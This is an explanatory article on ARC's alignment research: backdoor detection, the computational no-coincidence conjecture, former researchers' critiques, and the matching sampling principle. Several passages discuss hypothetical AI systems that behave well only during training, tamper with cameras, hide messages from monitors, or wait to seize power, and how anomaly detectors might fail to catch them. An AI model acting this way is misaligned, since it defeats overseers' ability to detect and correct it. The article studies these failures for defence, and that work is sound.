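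An attacker might be allowed to change the answers to at most one input in 2<sup>42</sup>. The trigger leads to one leaf in the original tree and another in the backdoored tree, and every input that reaches both leaves gets a changed answer. To stay within the limit, the two depths must add up to at least 42, so at least one leaf is 21 or more questions deep. The leaf in the original tree is unlikely to be that deep, because the attacker chose that tree before the trigger was picked at random. The deep leaf is therefore probably in the backdoored tree, so the defender can run the tree once and reject any input that reaches a leaf this deep.

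Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and they had few other examples. A natural way to detect backdoors in logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an improbable combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time, so this kind of detector would not flag it. The detector might work if it first rewrote the formula in an equivalent form.

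The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only while it recognises signs of training. The analogy is imperfect because such a model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data, not from chance, and the voting strategy may rely on the trigger being random. That strategy also works by learning new functions, and a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought that mechanistic defences were more likely to carry over to real models.

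### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All of these applications assume that a network's important behaviours have explanations. Some researchers ARC talked to shared this intuition and others did not, and the claim was so informal that it was hard to argue about. ARC formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

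The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm V, which runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

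1. for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers, each with n randomly chosen gates that take three bits and return three bits.

Property P is very unlikely to hold by chance. For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, each of these would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. The probability that none do is roughly one in 2<sup>1,500,000</sup>. There are fewer than 2<sup>232,000</sup> ways to build a circuit of this size using Neyman's recipe, so not even one would be expected to have the property by chance.

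Some circuits do have property P for an obvious reason. For example, one that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in a short piece of advice.

The checker V can accept a circuit without establishing that it has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Of the settings of those 2n bits, 2<sup>n</sup> end in n zeros, and each has about a one in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of still ending in n zeros after scrambling. On average about one of them does, and any that does violates P, so the circuit has roughly a 37% chance of having P. V should accept all such circuits once the advice points out the unchanged bits, even though most of them lack P. V is therefore closer to an evaluator of heuristic arguments than to a proof checker, and finding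 a good V would be progress on the formal definition that ARC had been looking for since 2022.

The second condition says 99% because with 100%, V would have to identify property P exactly, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that for any kind of problem where a short certificate can show that a solution exists, a short certificate can also show when there is none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman called 99% a "kind-of lazy" choice and suspected that the conjecture would still hold if 99% were replaced with all but an exponentially small share of circuits.

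ARC reached this formulation after several simpler ones turned out to be uninteresting. It first considered graphs with far more triangles than chance would predict. The principle held there, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, but ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to test its belief. It then tried ordinary circuits that always output 1, but many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output, and V could succeed without advice by testing a few inputs.

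### How far the conjecture can be tested

ARC wrote that its belief in the conjecture was at least partly "load-bearing" for its belief in its whole agenda. If the conjecture were false for a relevant reason, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. ARC had rarely named a mathematical result that would count so directly against its agenda.

In practice, though, the conjecture would be very hard to settle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by luck. A disproof would also be difficult. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up by an outside reader, points out that a disproof would imply NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. A disproof that assumed such statements would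 be easier to find, and would probably be enough to worry ARC.

The same post shows, as a partial result, that the 99% can be raised as close as one likes to the share of circuits that lack property P, under an extra assumption about how one computational problem can be translated into another. The checker may become exponentially slower as the permitted error shrinks. The post's author finds the assumption reasonable but is inclined to think the conjecture is false. In the replies to *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, an ARC researcher did not see why the assumption should hold.

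Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture as of December 2026, either by hand or with an AI system. The direct evidence comes from ARC's experiments on small reversible circuits. The circuits with property P had obvious structure that explained it, but this may not hold for larger circuits. Neyman said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

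Some readers of *A computational no-coincidence principle* doubted the general idea. One argued that most mathematical facts about simple programs, such as the fact that a certain program stops after exactly 100 steps, are true for no particular reason. ARC replied that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect by chance, given the number of cases considered. For example, ten bits can specify about a thousand programs, so if 1% of programs have some property by chance, about ten of those thousand will have it and need no explanation.

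Another reader suggested that ARC show that the conjecture implies something about neural networks, and sketched a version in which the surprising property is that a transformer predicts text well. The published conjecture covers only reversible circuits. A proof would show only that suitable advice exists, so it would not remove the main risk Christiano named in 2022, that explanations may be too hard to find.

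## Criticism from former ARC researchers, 2025

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In spring 2025, when ARC's plans for using explanations were still mostly untested, he published a long account, in three posts, of why he expected them to fail. The first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), is about finding explanations. The other two are about mechanistic anomaly detection and low probability estimation, the tasks ARC hoped to solve with explanations.

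Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the agenda roughly a 0% chance of working. He said his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%, and that he left because he had become so sceptical. He still thought the team might find a useful technique along the way, and that people should judge its results by the same standard as other interpretability research. The gap between the plan and the results troubled him most. He compared ARC to a team bridging the Atlantic, with some people laying bricks in Liverpool while others built the road in New York without knowing what the bridge would look like.

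He also warned that he might have misunderstood the plan. Soon after joining, he had volunteered to write public accounts of it, but he could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it most fully. So when he writes that ARC had no answer to a problem, the safest conclusion is that he could not learn of one in over a year as a full-time researcher there.

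### What an explanation has to cover

Matolcsi doubted that every surprising fact has a reason, even in mathematics. ARC's researchers had examined many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. One exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4, one can fill a square grid of that width with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. This more or less committed ARC to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation. Matolcsi thought this was an awkward belief to base an alignment plan on. ARC's replies did not address the example.

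Neural networks also raised the question of what exactly ARC wanted to explain. Suppose a model solves most of its problems by running code in a Python interpreter. A full explanation of its success has to include why the interpreter works, but the interpreter is not in the model's weights. ARC's answer was that the explanation only had to contain as much information about the interpreter as the model did. Matolcsi objected that this would explain why the model expects to succeed, whereas ARC wanted to explain why it actually does.

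Explanations that rely on somebody's goals are harder still. People who don't know where a shop's food comes from still expect to find it there, because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. An explanation of how an AI protects a diamond will probably need similar steps. But if the whole explanation is that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond, it fits sensor tampering just as well as actual protection. Matolcsi never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

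In the comments, an ARC researcher agreed that the aim was daunting but argued that the best case for the research depended on an intermediate goal, not on the two applications. The goal was "a formal framework for heuristic arguments" developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms would be, and described the applications as a proof of concept that ARC might revise. This is a reasonable way to run basic research, but it makes the applications a weaker test of success, because ARC could drop one that failed and keep the framework.

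ARC replied again in the same thread in 2026, evidently through Christiano after his return. On tools, the reply is clear that the explanation may include learned facts about the environment, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives an accurate result, and must then explain the AI's real accuracy given those facts. On goals, ARC conceded that nothing guarantees that an AI built by another AI will be aligned. It hoped to align current kinds of systems and give them good alignment techniques for building their successors. The reply doesn't resolve Matolcsi's shop example, since an explanation of a single plan may still have to rely on the goals of the people who carry it out.

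### Facts that come from data

Matolcsi worried most about what ARC called empirical regularities, meaning facts that a model learns from its training data and that no argument about its weights could derive. In his example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, which an explanation of GPT-2 can't include. ARC would have to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the data.

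Once ARC accepts some brute facts, it needs a reason to reject others. Somebody could observe that a model behaves nicely in every test and call this a regularity in the data, without explaining it further. They would then miss a model that behaves nicely only because it is waiting for a chance to take power. Matolcsi noticed that when a discussion at ARC got stuck, people often put the problem off until they had solved the problem of empirical regularities, and he came to think that the project was most likely to fail on empirical regularities.

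ARC had been avoiding the issue by studying small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The inputs to these tasks are exactly defined, so in principle everything has an explanation. Matolcsi supported this as a warm-up. He said he would be extremely impressed if one method could explain several networks doing different tasks, but he would need to look at the details before concluding much from success on a single task.

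The ARC researcher who proposed the intermediate goal at first hoped to reach it without dealing with real data. Matolcsi asked for an example of a goal that avoided empirical regularities and would still have many applications. After discussing this with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" and that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities, if only because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. They had found only one exception, estimating how often a model causes a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and did not find it compelling. The researcher still expected regularities to be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but now thought it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

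Another commenter had suggested making the inputs formal by using a second neural network to generate them from random numbers. The objection was that this only moves the problem to the generator, which also has to learn from real data and then has to be explained.

In 2026, ARC took a bolder position. When Matolcsi wrote his posts, ARC had been prepared to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. Christiano rejected this in his reply. ARC now expected to explain everything about a purely computational system, for example by working out from a chess program's mechanism that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. Only facts about data from an unknown source could be brute. Instead of drawing the line Matolcsi had asked for, Christiano proposed a preference for simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny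 part of a model, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts would not adopt it as a fact about the data.

Christiano's reply answers the example, but it depends on how one measures simplicity. A statement about a model is long if it has to include the model's weights, but short if the explanation can refer to the model, which it has to do anyway. ARC would need a measure that includes the weights in a statement's length, and Christiano's reply does not give one.

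*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026, adds a reason why brute facts about data might be safe. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. Gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world that way unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data. According to the same post, ARC had spent very little time on the problem. The 2025 concession therefore still held, and ARC had not yet tried out its proposed answer.

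### The cost of finding explanations

ARC's search for explanations would have a limited computing budget, which made capacity allocation one of the most pressing subproblems on its 2024 list.

Matolcsi argued that rewarding good explanations could waste all the available computation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory that connects them. By most measures, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. A search rewarded for this might spend its time rediscovering Newton's laws, which the model never knew. There is no limit to how much computation such discoveries could take, so the search might run out before it found anything dangerous. ARC could try to reward only explanations of what the model understands, but Matolcsi feared that this treated the model too much like a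 person. He also could not see what "understanding" would mean for a tiny network that picks the second-largest number.

One way around this was to assume that developers had a slow but reliable catastrophe detector, perhaps a weaker model that they trusted and gave a very long time to think about each action. Researchers could join the strong model and the detector into one system and explain why the combined system rarely reports a catastrophe. Tracing the explanation back from the detector's output should lead to the relevant parts of the strong model. Matolcsi wrote that ARC had no actual plan for this tracing, although most of its theoretical work in his last six months there assumed such a detector.

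A defender of the agenda replied in the comments that gradient descent already makes the same trade-offs. It leads a model to memorise Obama's name but to learn something more general about falling fruit, without explicit instructions to do so. A loss function for explanations could copy this by treating a fact as basic only if training did. Deception would not count as basic, because a deceptive model infers from its goals that it should deceive. The response, evidently from Matolcsi, was that in ordinary training a model only has to learn what improves performance. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming, which might not improve performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't improve it either.

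By 2026 ARC thought it could do without capacity allocation in this sense. It had meanwhile adopted the goal of matching random sampling, and Christiano's reply describes estimators that take a computing budget as well as an argument. For a random network, they should be accurate without any argument. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hoped to build a single explanation of about the same size during training. The explanation would describe the structure the network had learned, regardless of what questions people later asked. It would leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would compute when someone asked about them. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

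This mostly changes the problem rather than solving it, because the search no longer has to choose which behaviours matter but now has to capture all the structure in the model. Christiano accepted that this made the agenda look a lot more ambitious. A smaller allocation question also remains about which facts in the data to model. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer up to date enough to engage with it.

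### Where anomaly detection breaks down

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, his second post, Matolcsi starts with an easier variant that ARC called safe distillation. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same problems, and a detector has to detect when the fast one departs from what the slow one would do, without running the slow one. ARC vaguely hoped to match parts of one model with parts of the other. In Matolcsi's chess counterexample, the slow model is minimax, which follows every possible line of play to the end, and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which parts of that enormous search, so a detector would have nothing to compare if the network started making bad moves on purpose.

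Without a trusted model, the detector has to determine whether something happened for the usual reason. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. If no training episode contained nanobots, a detector that catches tampering will probably flag this defence too. Others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur but expected them only in outlandish cases, while Matolcsi expected one whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. He doubted that the disagreement had a definite meaning, because nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

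ARC's proposed remedy was to look for pictures that fall apart. If one deletes half of an honest AI's actions, the vault may end up empty, but all the cameras will agree that it is empty. If one deletes half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another does not. Matolcsi called this a clever idea and described cases where it would fail:

| What the AI does | What the cameras may show with half of it deleted | What the test concludes |
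|---|---|---|
| Locks out a thief | An empty vault on every camera | Honest, correctly |
| Fakes the picture on each camera | A diamond on some cameras only | Tampering, correctly |
| Hires people to fake the pictures | A diamond on every camera, or on none | Honest, wrongly |
| Protects the diamond and the cameras from a thief who fakes pictures | A diamond on some cameras only | Tampering, wrongly |

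ARC acknowledged that the last case was a weak spot and had no solution. For hired helpers, the idea was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the step in which they fake one particular camera. Matolcsi could not tell what that meant. An honest defence of the diamond also relies on gravity staying constant, and he did not know whether deleting that assumption would break the picture. Checking every combination of actions would also take exponential time, although he thought a cleverer search could probably solve this. He supported experiments that disrupt a model's plans or activations to see whether this exposes deception, but did not see why they needed heuristic explanations.

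He also doubted that a detector would catch an AI that behaves well until it can seize power. Such an AI has arguably done everything for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. Filan had raised a similar objection with Xu in 2023. Matolcsi never understood why there had to be a description of the AI's usual reasons that excluded the betrayal but allowed for the nanobots.

In the comments on his first post, the ARC researcher named false alarms as one of his three biggest objections, along with empirical regularities and a problem with low probability estimation, and said that Christiano still seemed to think all three could be resolved. A year later, nobody had answered the objection about usual reasons. The Alignment Research Center had mostly set anomaly detection aside and listed it as optional. The person who wrote its 2026 overview could not begin to explain how anomaly detection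 would work, did not get the sense that anyone else at ARC could either, and wrote that nobody had turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture.

### Where low probability estimation breaks down

Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, begins with a problem about correlation. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 1 in 5,000, 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

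ARC held that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the weights represented a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it, and otherwise the explanation could omit it. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it left the estimates with little practical use, since a model probably lacks knowledge of how often real prompts will trigger its odd behaviour.

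The estimates might still work as a training signal. An attacker would look for distributions of inputs on which the estimated risk was high, and developers would train the model to lower it. Matolcsi objected with an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had been able to factor. The AI can check the factors immediately, but any distribution that people could write down in advance would have at most an astronomically small probability of producing them. Even a perfect estimator would therefore report an astronomically small risk, and the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise. ARC acknowledged this and thought that worst-case alignment would need a more sophisticated version of the method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one. This was another of the three objections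 that most concerned the ARC researcher, and no reply in the comments resolves it.

His greatest doubt was whether anyone could make such estimates at all. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random English words and trying to estimate the probability that it would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible. He also counted Wu and Hilton's experiment as a negative result for ARC's ideas. That was a fair reading before Parulekar and Liu scored the methods differently.

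ARC's usual answer was again that the estimate only had to be as good as what the model knows. Matolcsi considered two meanings of this. The first was that the estimate should reflect whatever had shaped the model during training. People at ARC sometimes called this "what SGD knows", referring to stochastic gradient descent. Matolcsi tried to explain the idea but admitted that he was repeating half-remembered words. The second was that a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and that developers should extract it. But extracting a belief that a model is hiding is the ELK problem, which low probability estimation was supposed to help solve. The ELK report did not formally define "know", and ARC's plan still relied on the word three years later.

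### A critic who partly changed his mind

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in the spring of 2024. He liked the people and much of their research, but by the end he rejected the premise that a single formal language could combine proofs with statistical reasoning. He thought the two only happened to overlap in examples like twin primes. He wrote that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that this doesn't mean a single theory unites chemistry and information.

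In the comments on ARC's 2024 overview, Vaintrob asked for a less ambitious version of the agenda that would test its assumptions on particular models and was not meant to be the foundation of all interpretability. Hilton replied that this was "probably the best critique of ARC's research agenda that I have read".

Vaintrob then withdrew the central objection. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (Vaintrob, 2025), he credits a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with helping him see how the no-coincidence principle connects statistical and mathematical reasoning. For example, if a circuit's output bit is always 0, the bit may depend on only three of the inputs. Three bits have eight possible settings, so a random rule would give 0 for all of them once in 256 times, which is unlikely but no great coincidence. Or the circuit may output 0 as long as the Riemann hypothesis,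 then unproved, holds over some range of numbers. The first reason is statistical and the second is a mathematical theorem, so a complete account of why circuits have this property needs both.

He kept several narrower criticisms. Some true statements have no proof, so some reasons will always be out of reach. Cryptography can hide other reasons from anyone without a secret key, and he did not expect heuristic arguments to help much against an AI that conceals messages this way. He also thought ARC's number theory examples misled mathematicians, and its results were not yet exciting enough to show that the field was productive. He advised spending less effort on universal questions about logic and cryptography, and more on what one can learn about a particular system under particular assumptions. He believed ARC was already moving that way.

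A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that a property may hold for different reasons in different circuits. Averaging over all circuits with the property mixes these reasons together, but ARC needs to know which one applies to the circuit in question. This point is also relevant to anomaly detection.

### How ARC handled the criticism

ARC linked to Matolcsi's posts from its blog, even though he gave its main plan almost no chance of working. It recommended them to readers, possibly including job applicants, who wanted to study its plans and understand the objections. It suggested reading at least the first section of its 2024 overview beforehand. Matolcsi thanked ARC for supporting his writing even though much of it was negative.

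However, ARC did not say in the blog notice which objections it accepted. The concession about empirical regularities and the fuller answer from 2026 both appear in comments, as one researcher's view. Someone who read only ARC's blog in 2025 would have learned that there were objections, but not that an ARC researcher agreed with one of the most serious.

Matolcsi wrote that many of the key questions ARC was working on had never been written down, and took much of the blame for this. He and Vaintrob had both tried hard to understand the plan while they worked at ARC, but Vaintrob found the idea he was missing only after he left, and Matolcsi never found some of the ideas he was missing. This suggests that the plan was hard to test, even for ARC's own staff, mainly because it existed largely in conversation, not because ARC kept it secret.

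## The matching sampling principle, 2025

In November 2025, ARC announced a new standard for its research in *Competing with sampling*: an estimate deduced from a network's weights should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Eric Neyman, who wrote the announcement, admitted that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress or deciding that a method was good enough.

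Neyman gave three reasons for preferring the new standard. It had a philosophical justification, because ARC believed that mechanistic estimates should be able to compete with sampling. ARC could check whether a method met it by experiment or by proof. A method that met it would also be useful for tasks such as estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Neyman credited the new goal with most of ARC's progress in 2025, which had been the fastest since Neyman first worked there as an intern in 2022.

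Hilton had made a similar point a few weeks earlier in his talk on low probability estimation. He said that when ARC measured explanations in bits of surprise, it was always confusing why a particular formal requirement was necessary. Under the new standard, a good explanation lets an algorithm make good estimates, and Hilton asked what use an explanation would be if it did not.

### What ARC wanted to estimate

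The announcement starts from the kind of training plan that Matolcsi had criticised. In this plan, a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of GPT-5s that investigate each output at length, returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. Developers search for a distribution of inputs on which the detector returns 1 as often as possible, then train the model so that the detector returns 1 less often. The detector may be too slow to run on every output after deployment, so developers have to use it during training.

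Both the search and the training need an estimate of how often the detector returns 1. Neyman gives an example in which knowing the structure of the system could make this much faster than sampling alone. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>, so it would take roughly 10<sup>18</sup> samples to see one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples in all.

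These figures are only orders of magnitude. A million samples contain one case of a one-in-a-million condition on average, but about 37% of the time they contain none, which makes the estimated product zero. With 100 million samples for each condition, the separate estimates would typically be within about 10% of the truth, and the total number of samples would still be over three billion times smaller than 10<sup>18</sup>. ARC wanted a method that went further than this example, which still samples the three conditions. Neyman expected to do better by also understanding the structure of each condition.

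### The first version and its loophole

In ARC's notation, M is an architecture, θ is its parameters, and M<sub>θ</sub> is the resulting network with the catastrophe detector attached. The network takes a string x of random bits and returns a number. π is the explanation, and G<sub>M</sub> is an estimator designed for M. The tolerance ε sets the budget, since sampling to that tolerance would take 1/ε² runs of the network. 𝔼<sub>x</sub> and Var<sub>x</sub> are the average and variance over random inputs.

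Neyman's first attempt at the matching sampling principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G<sub>M</sub>, such that for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε above 0:

1. G<sub>M</sub>(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M<sub>θ</sub>) / ε²);
2. (G<sub>M</sub>(θ, π, ε) − 𝔼<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(x)])² ≤ ε² Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(x)];
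3. G<sub>M</sub> is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of a single output. That is the expected squared error from averaging 10,000 random samples. The O means that constant factors don't count.

Because of the order of the clauses, the estimator has to be ready before anyone chooses the parameters, and it has to work for every choice, including an adversary's. This keeps the worst-case ambition of 2021. Only the explanation may depend on the parameters. ARC wanted the explanation to be short so that developers could learn it alongside the network without slowing training much. ARC also thought a short explanation should be enough, because an object with much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

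Neyman then pointed out that this version doesn't work, because the explanation can contain the answer without explaining anything. If the network's average output is 0.49, π can be the number 0.49, and the estimator can copy it, which is fast and perfectly accurate.

To repair this, ARC gave the network a second input, a context c. One can think of each context as a different question about the same network. Someone first fixes the explanation, then draws c at random, and the estimator has to give the average output for that context. The condition on time stays the same, and the condition on error becomes:

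𝔼<sub>c</sub>[(G<sub>M</sub>(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)]]

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> different averages, too many for an explanation the size of a trillion-parameter network to list. The explanation has to describe structure that is useful across contexts. ARC was "willing to stand behind" this version.

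The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over contexts. Neyman explained that requiring accuracy for every context c would be too much, because a network could treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Since π comes before c, the estimator would then have to analyse the worst possible program with no explanation of it.

This concession weakens the link to the training plan because developers following that plan search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe, and a distribution found that way is not a random context. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2026, Christiano allowed for extra advice when somebody picks out a very specific question, but the 2025 statement does not include this allowance.

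### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the conditions on time and error without an explanation, on average over its draws. The principle would therefore be trivial without its third condition, which requires the method to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of that term.

Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from its structure. Neyman illustrated this with an estimator whose explanation suggests that the average output is 0 and gives no other information. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because its explanation gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that some short explanation shows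 why, but the estimator should not return 1 until it is given that explanation.

Mike Winer, another ARC researcher, gave a fuller account in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons in different layers are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. This holds even if the samples come from a mechanistically derived statistical model of an earlier layer. Otherwise, a complicated calculation could hide a small sampling step that breaks the rule.

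Winer applied the rule to the share of whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. With no other information, one presumes that the two scores are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated, so the estimated average is 0. If one then factors 10,000 numbers and finds that 5,100 score +1, the total is 200. Sampling divides this total by 10,000 to get an average of 0.02, so it estimates the share at 51%. The mechanistic estimator divides it by 2<sup>30</sup> to get about 0.0000002, so it estimates the share at about 50.00001%.

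The 10,000 numbers may be chosen at random in both cases. Winer stated that an estimator can use randomness to decide what to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from what it finds. Neyman had offered a simpler test, whether the algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but warned that it was not entirely correct.

Mechanistic estimates can be badly wrong. If the scores of different numbers were related after all, Winer's estimator might perform terribly. ARC claims that some argument would then explain the relationship, and that the estimator could use this argument as advice.

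Winer also associated the word with breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot combine to cause harm. No single neuron can be deceptive, and deception depends on how neurons interact, so analysing them one at a time would miss it. The pieces therefore have to be unrelated to one another as well as simple. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms with no known correlation. This explains why ARC wanted the condition for safety, though Winer suspected it was a weaker requirement than the main rule.

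ARC's position is that it can manage without a definition for now. Neyman wrote that ARC's opinions about what counts were strong enough to guide its research. Hilton said that few edge cases remained, but that ARC could not yet write a definition that others could check against. This is probably good enough for a small team choosing its own problems, but an outsider who thought they had met the standard would still need ARC to rule on the third condition.

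### A circuit that depends on 10 bits

ARC believes the principle because it thinks any quantity reflects some mixture of structure and chance. An explanation can describe the structure, and the estimator can spend its time on the rest. Neyman illustrated this with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation suggests that it should output 1 on half of its inputs, but it actually does so on 49%.

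With 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, a gap this large cannot be due to chance. If every input gave an independent random output, the average would differ from 50% by far less than a trillionth of a percentage point. A mechanistic method has to find what causes the gap, while a sampling method can detect it with about 10,000 samples, which give a typical error of half a percentage point.

One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs, which also causes errors in mean propagation. An explanation can identify the shared inputs, and the estimator can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

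Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are 1,024 settings of these bits, and if each gives a random output, the share of 1s will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. A result of 49% is therefore due to chance. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, so that the estimator can run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings and get the exact answer.

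The estimator may not have time for all 1,024. In that case it should check as many settings as it can and presume that the rest split evenly. If the outputs for the 1,024 settings are like coin flips, the typical errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 960 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

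Sampling comes closest at 512 runs, where its typical error is twice as large. ARC's principle requires only a match because, when the budget covers a substantial part of the unstructured work, even a full understanding of the structure gives only a modest advantage. Neyman expected that a mechanistic estimator that matched sampling for every possible network would do far better on trained networks, because they have a great deal of structure. The circuit supports this to some extent, but its structure can be described in one sentence, and nobody knows how to describe the structure of a large trained network.

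### Building the explanation during training

The principle as stated so far guarantees only that a good explanation exists. Neyman acknowledged that this guarantee is not very useful if nobody can find the explanation, and gave a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain".

In this version, a training algorithm T turns a string s of random bits into finished parameters T(s). The random bits determine the network's starting weights and the training data used at each step. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same bits into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The error condition now averages over training runs as well as contexts:

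𝔼<sub>c,s</sub>[(G<sub>M</sub>(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − 𝔼<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>T(s)</sub>(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼<sub>c,s</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>T(s)</sub>(c, x)]]

E works in parallel with T. As gradient descent adds structure to the network, E records it in the explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, following the training is also meant to handle obfuscated networks.

The original version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can find the worst parameters and E the most helpful explanation. ARC expects the principle to hold under tighter limits too, with E needing about as much time and memory as T. If finding an explanation took as long as training the network, safety would double the computation required, which Neyman called a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In 2021, ARC had wanted a solution that used about as much computation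 as ordinary training, so that developers would have no incentive to skip it. Doubling the computation would give them more incentive to skip it, and the increase could be by a constant factor greater than two.

ARC described two further variations. One removes ε by replacing the network with a program that runs it m times and averages the results. The program's output has 1/m of the variance of the network's output, so matching one run of the program is the same as matching m samples of the network. The two versions are almost equivalent, but a single estimator would have to work for every m.

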